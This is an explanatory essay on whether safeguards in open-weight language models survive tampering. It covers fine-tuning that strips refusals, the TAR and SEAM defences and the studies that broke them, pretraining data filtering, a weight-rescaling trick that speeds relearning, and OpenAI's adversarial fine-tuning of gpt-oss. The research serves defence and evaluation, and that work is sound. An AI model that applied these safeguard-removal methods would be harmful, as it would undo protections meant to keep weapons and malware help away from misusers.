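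Safety training can therefore look successful even if it changes only the opening of a model's answers. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave, before and after safety training, to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. This is probably because the example answers people write for training don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then stop. And when developers reward the model's own answers, few of those answers have a harmful opening, so the training rarely corrects what would come next.

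A change this small is easy to undo. When the same researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful questions and answers, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six.

Training can make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training scheme that makes harmful text less likely well into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. This helps against users who trick a model past its opening refusal, but making refusals survive further training is harder.

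In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). In tests with the AI safety group Alice, altered models answered prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation instead of refusing, though such answers can be wrong. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models and said it tests its own models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

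The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, though some downloads were probably automatic. Bengio and colleagues were somewhat reassured that many users lack the skill to remove safeguards. This is less reassuring if those users can download a model with the safeguards already removed.

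### How TAR rehearses the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a safeguard that fine-tuning would not remove. Their main version is meant to stop a model from supplying expert knowledge relevant to weapons, and it works by simulating attacks during training:

1. The developer starts with an ordinary chat model and gives it a basic safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous subjects.
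2. A program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, where each step is one update to the weights.
3. It measures how far the attacked version has recovered the dangerous knowledge, and calculates a change to the original weights that should make the next attack less successful.
4. It also measures how well the original still handles harmless text, and calculates a change that should preserve this ability.
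5. It applies both changes to the original, discards the attacked version and goes back to step 2. The researchers ran 750 rounds, with attacks that used different kinds of data.

In symbols, if θ stands for the weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

A loss, written L, is a number that training is meant to reduce. The expression attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is small if the model with those weights is still safe. E means the average over the simulated attacks. L_retain, which preserves ordinary ability, adds the model's error in predicting harmless text to a measure of how far its internal activity on that text has drifted since the developer added the basic safeguard. The two λs set the balance between the losses, which for biology was 4 to 1 in favour of tamper resistance.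 Without L_retain, the developer could get perfect resistance by replacing the weights with random numbers.

The researchers got better results when L_TR maximised the attacked model's uncertainty than when it maximised the attacker's training error, which is an obvious choice. When they maximised the error, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell, so the attacker only had to keep going. Maximising uncertainty trains the model to spread its guesses about the next token of a dangerous text as evenly as possible. By the end of training, the model did this throughout the simulated attack.

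TAR was tested on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject area, most of them 500 steps long. The test used multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge closely related to weapons work, where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Subject | Score with no safeguard | TAR before the attacks | TAR after the attacks (average) | Best rival method after the attacks |
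|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This was an impressive advance on the other methods, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Tamirisa and colleagues also made a version to protect refusals, which helped much less. After the attacks, it gave harmful answers in 63.9% of cases, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

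### Models that are meant to destroy themselves

TAR tries to keep a model safe after an attack. Henderson and colleagues had earlier suggested a different approach in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), training a model to resist being adapted to a harmful task while still working for its intended purpose. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

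SEAM relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a. The loss on harmless text then changes by approximately

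−η (g_a · g_b).

The product g_a · g_b is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. SEAM trains the model to make them opposite. The change above is then positive, so a small step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. However, the formula holds only for small steps near the starting point, and a real attack may move the model far from there.

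The full objective has three terms:

L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd.

L_sd, the self-destructive loss, is the similarity between the two gradients, which ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions. L_ul makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps, each of which damages the model. L_up trains the model to refuse the same requests, which also keeps it stable. When the researchers left this term out, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

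SEAM is the closest of these safeguards to Westinghouse's air brake. Harmful training itself damages the model, just as a torn hose itself applies a train's brakes. Nobody has to notice the attack or send a signal, so SEAM works even on a laptop that is never online. For a chatbot, being unable to write anything useful is a reasonable safe state.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 1,000 harmful examples and attacks of increasing strength. Strong attacks removed the safeguards of most other protected models and left their general ability intact. The SEAM model resisted weak attacks, and the strongest attack reduced its average score on general tests from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some of them. The effect also carried over to categories of harmful content that SEAM had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on half of the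 categories and attacked it with the other half, the strongest attack cut its general score to 26.6%, while an unprotected model still scored 48.9%.

This kind of fail-safe should not go off when an honest user adapts the model, and in these tests it mostly didn't. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the SEAM model solved 17.3% of them, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary model. Training on 2,000 harmless questions that sound sensitive did not damage the SEAM model either.

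Unlike a railway company, an attacker can make as many copies of the model as they like. If one attempt ruins the model, they can go back to the file they downloaded and try again with different settings. Wang and colleagues found a ruined model extremely hard to repair, but an attacker with a backup has no reason to repair it. When a model self-destructs, the attacker therefore loses one attempt, which in these experiments meant 250 steps of training.

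The other weakness is that an attack may not trigger the safeguard. At Lac-Mégantic, the automatic brake did not respond to a slow leak. SEAM responds to training that follows the harmful gradient. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens if an attacker trains for a specific harmful task while taking care to preserve the model's abilities. SEAM withstood the few such countermeasures they tried, but they did not test it on very large models.

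*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes a subtler kind of failure. The models behave normally until someone removes their refusals, and then a significant share of their answers is wrong, with nothing to show which ones. Seven of the eight models tested met criteria Russinovich had set in advance. The tests concentrated on attackers who have no independent source of correct information, whereas someone who wants malware can run the code to see if it works. Russinovich also lists designing safe decoy answers as an open problem, since a wrong recipe for a dangerous chemical might still hurt somebody.

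### What other researchers found

Within months of TAR's publication, a team that included some of the researchers behind the work on shallow refusals repeated three of TAR's own test attacks, using the original code (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They ran each attack five times, with different randomness in each run. In the most successful run of each attack, the model scored over 60% on the biology questions, close to its score before TAR.

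An average over many attacks is a poor measure of a safeguard, because an attacker keeps only the best result. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With 20 attempts, it is almost 99%.

Qi and colleagues also found that a minor change to the settings made the attack succeed consistently. Much of TAR's resistance seemed to come from a disturbance in the first few steps of an attack, which the new settings smoothed out. The side effects were larger than the original tests had suggested. The protected model often produced gibberish in reply to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on a set of school maths problems dropped from 74.4% to 4.8%. At the time, TAR's inventors claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but their revised paper reduces that claim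 to hundreds.

In *TamperBench*, published in February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues made this kind of checking systematic. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They counted a result only if the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge, so a model that destroyed itself under attack would have counted as successfully defended. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

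Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but its general knowledge score was only 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 0.08 of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models themselves. TAR reduced average harmfulness on one of them, from 0.85 to 0.79, and had no effect on the other two. They didn't test SEAM, but they did test SDD, a related method meant to degrade a model's answers during harmful training. On two models, the scores with SDD were within 0.04 of the scores with no defence.

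In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM and TAR against two well-known attacks that need little compute and no further training. The more effective attack raised SEAM's share of harmful answers from 2% or less to more than 70% on all three sets of questions. TAR held up better, but it still gave harmful answers several times as often as before on two of the three sets.

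These figures probably overstate what a single attempt would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 settings and counted a question as a success if any of them worked. But ten settings chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full effect on average. Another limitation is that they trained both defences themselves and tested TAR's refusal version, which had never been one of its stronger uses. Still, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a smaller Llama model, whose self-destructive safeguard is triggered only if the attacker trains the model.

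### Why training against known attacks is not enough

A simulated attack covers only the cases its designer thought of. TAR's training used attacks of 64 steps, while a real attacker can carry on for as long as they like. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses this mismatch mathematically. During training, the defence has to estimate which change to the weights would best protect the model after an attack. For small step sizes η, the relative error of this estimate is at most about

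η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)].

T_train is the number of steps in the simulated attack and T_test the number in the real one. M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the gradients for harmful and safe text can change as the weights move, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. If the developer simulates 64 steps and the attacker takes 500, the difference in the second term is 436. Simulating 500 steps would remove that term but leave the first, which grows with the length of the attack. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a defence may do better, but the proof assumes that the attacker uses the same data and step size as the simulation, which the developer can't enforce.

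The same paper introduces PATCHER, a defence that simulates longer attacks. Running a long attack before every update would take too much computation, so PATCHER records the total change an attack makes to the weights and reuses it for several updates. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning ranged from 16% to 71%, depending on the attacker's data and the test. The range was 25% to 76% with plain safety training and 72% to 97% with TAR, so TAR was worse than no special defence in these tests. PATCHER is an improvement, but a developer could hardly call a model safe to release on the basis of a defence that still allows up to 71% harmful answers.

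Attacks that need no training show a more basic problem, which is that most of these defences hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and there are many ways to reach it. Kuo and colleagues added a defence against one of their own attacks to TAR, and the combination resisted both that attack and fine-tuning better than TAR alone. It still gave harmful answers to 67% of requests under their attack and 43% after fine-tuning.

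### What a fair claim of resistance would state

Qi and colleagues compare a tamper-resistant model to a safe. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives, and a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is long enough for a guard to arrive.

A developer's claim about a model could be just as specific. It should give the attacker's budget in steps, computing time and money, and describe the data the attacker had. It should list the methods the testers tried, the number of attempts at each, and the worst and average results, along with the methods they left out. It should also state how much ordinary ability the model loses because of the defence, and whether anyone other than the defence's inventors has tried to break it.

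For TAR, such a claim might read: "On an 8-billion-parameter model, 26 fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps, raised the average biology score from 28% to 35%. Repeating some of the attacks has raised it above 60%. We did not test methods other than fine-tuning. The defence lowers scores on other subjects from 67% to 55%." A company or a regulator could use this claim, although it sounds less impressive than "tamper-resistant".

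Developers might be able to meet a legal requirement that a model withstand a named set of attacks, up to a stated budget, if that budget is low enough. No method published so far would let them meet a requirement that nobody be able to remove the safeguards.

### Is it enough to make removal expensive?

Defenders of this research can reply that an imperfect safeguard is still useful. *Self-Destructing Models* aimed to increase the computing power, data and talent that a misuser needs, as a supplement to other protections, and did not claim to stop everyone. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make misuse harder for some attackers.

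TamperBench offers some support for this. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full attack, no tuned defence brought harmfulness below 0.82. Protection against weak attacks is also useful to honest developers, such as a company adapting a model for customer service, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

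Removing safeguards currently costs too little to deter many people from deliberate misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to pay, because others can download the result. If removal costs $50 and 3,700 people download the model, the average from the Financial Times figures, the cost is just over a cent per person. A defence that made removal a thousand times more expensive would raise this to about $13.50, which would still not deter a serious criminal.

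But somebody would have to spend the $50,000 first. Most hobbyists who now publish altered models for fun would stop, and there might be a handful of altered versions instead of thousands. Hosting sites could then look for those few. A delay would help too. The software's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If removing them took six months, people would have some time to prepare for whatever the model makes easier.

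A misuser can also pick a different model, so a defence on one model achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable one without it. The rival's model may well be better at ordinary tasks, since TAR lowers the score on unrelated subjects by about a sixth. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to leave such defences out unless their competitors use them too.

These safeguards take little effort to remove, largely because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. An attacker would presumably need more effort to teach it something it never learned, which is the argument for keeping dangerous material out of the training data altogether.

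## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Chemical engineers call this approach inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it with equipment that can fail, such as a relief valve. In June 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and released tonnes of hot, flammable cyclohexane. The explosion killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued afterwards that plants should keep less of such materials, because "what you don't have, can't leak". For example, a plant might make a poisonous ingredient only as needed instead of storing a tankful.

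For a language model, the equivalent is to remove dangerous text from the data before training. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict the next token of a large body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered that text and then tried to teach the resulting models the material that had been removed. The team came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that publishes open models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

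### Choosing what to remove

The researchers wanted to keep out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a safer stand-in, they used a public collection of 24,453 scientific papers on related subjects, such as how viruses become more infectious, and a set of multiple-choice questions on the same material. Their filter worked in three steps:

1. A large language model read 15,231 of the papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms.
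2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web pages, went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers left out those above a chosen threshold.

Searching for words takes very little computation, and it left only about one document in twelve for the more computationally intensive classifier to process. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

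The researchers also tried a "strong" filter, which skips the classifier and discards everything the word list flags. This removed 8.4% of the web pages. Most of these were probably harmless, because fewer than half of the documents the list flagged in a test were unwanted, and unwanted documents are much rarer on the web than in the test. The list did catch 98% of the unwanted documents in that test. False alarms matter less here than in a runtime monitor, since no customer is waiting for an answer and the developer can use other text instead.

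### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions. They repeated some documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. One training run took about five days on 128 chips, and the contract for all the runs cost $476,000. The models are weak by current standards. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered one could answer half of the hazardous biology questions.

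Many of those questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, and three other language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also ran a version in which they did not show the model the four answers, and instead compared the probabilities it assigned to each. The "weak" filter below used the classifier only in the second stage of training.

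| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score 25% on the biology questions. The strong filter lowered the model's score to that level when the answer options were hidden. When they were shown, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because some answers could still be worked out from the questions themselves. Filtering hardly changed general ability, which is an advantage over TAR.

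For comparison, the researchers gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering.

### Teaching the knowledge back

The two approaches differed much more under attack. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the withheld papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after training. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no hazardous biology knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to add the dangerous knowledge by accident.

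But 10,000 steps is not many, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in rented computing, no more than the amount assumed in the earlier example for removing a model's refusals.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, which someone who only wants to remove refusals hardly needs. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting this data to be the main obstacle. The project that produced their set of papers and exam questions cost more than $200,000, though it also covered other subjects, and real weapons material would probably be harder to collect. But the papers came from PubMed, a public database, and an attacker doesn't need to write exam questions.

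Maiwald and colleagues, some of them also at the AI Security Institute, studied a case in which the filtered data is easy to get. They trained models to predict missing parts of proteins and left all viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at viral proteins but had little effect on their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

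Results for language models vary widely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest model, undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Removing only the medical tokens from each document raised the figure to 13 times. It also preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

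Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a document filter even easier to undo. Their filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a short novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They then added, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With this change, matching the unfiltered model took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

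Both of these studies measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can probably improve at that by learning the style of journal articles as well as their facts. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, which a model has to learn more or less one by one. This may explain much of the difference between 100,000 tokens and 305 million. A developer therefore can't say how much training it takes to undo filtering without also saying what counts as recovering the knowledge.

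### A filtered model can still read

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions, each easy for a layperson to answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

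The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. This is a good reply when the question is about a single fact, but a weaker one when an agent can search the web, read forty papers and work out which of their methods fit together. The agent's user might not know which papers to look for or be able to understand them.

The research organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, describe measures taken before training as "uniquely durable" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They also recommend combining filtering with other defences, partly because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone shows it. A better filter would not fix this, because people want a model that can use what they show it.

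For a hosted model, the weakness can be an advantage. A provider could filter the model's training data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. It could later remove that access without retraining the model.

### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

Biology suited this experiment because the relevant facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to guess which mutation helped a particular virus spread through the air. By contrast, a model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text. That filtering sometimes made models easier to trick, possibly because they needed examples of bad behaviour to recognise it.

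*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly reports that removing a whole field of science from training data seems to give lasting protection, while removing narrow topics does not. One attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, appeared ineffective. The paper leaves open whether filtering can limit abilities such as hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones.

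Hacking ability is hard to filter out because a model learns programming from millions of ordinary programs, manuals and discussions of bugs, and no small group of documents contains the dangerous part. Someone who wants to repair a security flaw has to understand it much as an attacker does. A developer could leave out ready-made attack code, but a model that programs well might work out the attack for itself. To be confident that the model couldn't hack, the developer would probably have to remove most of its programming ability as well, and few people would want the result. Chemical engineers face the same limit, because they can reduce the amount of petrol stored at a refinery, but the refinery still has to make it.

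Leaving out knowledge can also make a model's behaviour harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with whole documents removed from its training data refused ordinary questions almost as often. The model with only individual tokens removed learned to tell medical questions from ordinary ones better than an unfiltered model did.

### The challenge of October 2026

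Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that a model can lack a piece of knowledge completely and still learn it almost at once. Their proof uses a model with a single weight, *a*, that multiplies its input *x* by *a*. The input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is *x* itself. If *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is

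½(*a* − 1)²,

and its gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, and the model gets every answer right. No guarantee based only on missing information can promise more than one step of resistance, because it would have to hold for this model too.

The proof is sound, but O'Brien and colleagues reported test results and offered no such guarantee. The more serious challenge to those results concerns parameterization, the specific set of weights a model uses to compute its output. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1.

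But the two versions learn at very different speeds. Suppose the product of the weights should be 2, the loss is half the squared error, and each step has size 0.01. If the weights start at 1 and 1, one step raises both to 1.01 and their product to about 1.02, and the product takes more than 100 steps to reach 1.98. If they start at 10 and 0.1, one step raises the smaller weight to 0.2, and the product is almost exactly 2. Weights that are even further apart can make a step overshoot. If they start at 20 and 0.05, the first step raises the product to 5.

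Large language models contain many such pairs. A model multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to calculate how much each earlier word matters for predicting the next one. An attacker can multiply the query weights by 8 and divide the key weights by 8 without changing any answer. This takes one pass through the file and no data.

Rosati and colleagues did this to two of the original Deep Ignorance models. They fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on 1,173 of the hazardous biology questions and kept 100 others for testing. The figures are averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

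| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Score on questions used in training | Score on new questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Strong filter | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter, sped up | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The rescaled filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that safety measures in pretraining "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for parameterization.

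This experiment is too small to support such a strong conclusion. A high score on questions used in training may only show that the model memorised them. On new questions, the sped-up filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, and 100 questions are too few to tell whether that gap is real or due to chance. The researchers sped up only the filtered model. An attacker could rescale an unfiltered model too, and if that made it learn faster, the gap might widen again.

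The attack was also very different from the original. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions, including those that other models could answer without reading the question, so their models may partly have been learning to guess. The unscaled filtered model ended at 45.3% on new questions, about the same score as always choosing the longest answer.

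All four versions used one fixed step size and the simplest training method, and Rosati and colleagues note that other methods need their own analysis. Rathi and Radford chose the best step size for each model they attacked, as did Glarou and Jaggi, and both pairs still found large differences between defences. Parameterization is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, although changing the step size can't undo every kind of rescaling.

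The challenge does show that a count of fine-tuning steps is an unreliable measure of resistance. In a much smaller model that had undergone unlearning, the same kind of rescaling cut the fine-tuning needed for recovery from 280 steps to 25, though in only one run. A developer who says that a filtered model withstands 10,000 steps should therefore let testers rescale the model before they fine-tune it. Elsewhere in their paper, Rosati and colleagues are more moderate and accept that filtering can be useful without such a guarantee.

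### No switch to reach

However that dispute ends, filtering avoids the problem that defeated the recall of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The developer does the work before release, so every download starts without the dangerous knowledge, including copies on offline machines and copies held by people who would ignore a recall order. Like SEAM, it works without a signal from anyone. Filtering leaves less in the file to misuse, but it doesn't respond when something goes wrong, so strictly speaking it isn't a fail-safe.

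Anyone with a copy can still put the knowledge back, and models derived from that copy may then contain it. Filtering also doesn't affect models that are already public, and a developer who discovers a danger after training may have to retrain from scratch.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models. In their experiments, when they left only some families of viruses out of training, the models generally did not compensate by learning from the others, so an attacker would need data on the relevant family. Such controls would come too late for sequences and papers that are already public, but they might work for new ones.

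## Testing before a release that cannot be undone: gpt-oss

A developer that leaves dangerous material out of training still has to find out how the finished model could be misused. If it discovers a danger late in a hosted model, it can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot recall published weights, so it has to discover the danger before releasing them.

OpenAI reached that point in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that OpenAI had postponed the release in July, citing safety concerns. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, but OpenAI compressed it to about 65 GB so that it runs on a single high-end chip.

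In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. Developers of open models had until then mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to its risk when anyone can remove the refusals.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training tools. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The attack had two parts:

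1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it in the dangerous subject. For biology, it practised searching the web and answering specialist questions, including some about laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes in them. For computer security, it worked on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

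OpenAI compared the result with its hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 was meant to show whether the model reached the "High" level of capability in OpenAI's safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. OpenAI used the open models to judge how much danger gpt-oss would add to what misusers could already download.

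### What the attack achieved

In biology, the fine-tuned model did well on written questions and worse on practical laboratory problems:

| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
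| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

Wallace and colleagues found that the model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the final version of the model, reports that o3 scored higher on practical know-how too. In separate tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's model by three to five points.

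Training the model to hack made little difference. The trained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising ideas too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of puzzles solved within *k* attempts as

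1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and α allows for repeated attempts failing for the same reason. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

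OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject, and the company released gpt-oss.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, for example by adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures.

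METR (2025) describes a deliberately narrow review. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days and didn't ask METR whether it should release the model. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. The earlier model o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published laboratory procedures, so a good deal depended on that test. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI replied that it weighed test results, safeguards and other evidence together. OpenAI later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. The reviewers could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make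 the model dangerous, but they could not tell what result would have stopped the release.

### Many small additions

On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if someone who wants to misuse it can download an equally capable one. The comparison may have overstated the added risk, since the researchers didn't fine-tune the other models to maximize their harmful capabilities.

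SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's model, the best open model at the time. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. This raised the standard of comparison. By this measure, gpt-oss added less to what open models could already do, because two other companies had published their models' weights first.

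Suppose every developer follows the rule that a new open model may score at most three points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability. If the best open model scores 30% and experts score 54%, open models can reach the experts' level in eight releases, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A fixed limit on the score would prevent it, provided that developers don't raise the limit as they approach it. Outsiders can check whether they have raised it only if the limit is public.

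Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. If two models score the same but one needs a rack of servers and the other a single chip, publishing the second adds more risk than the comparison suggests.

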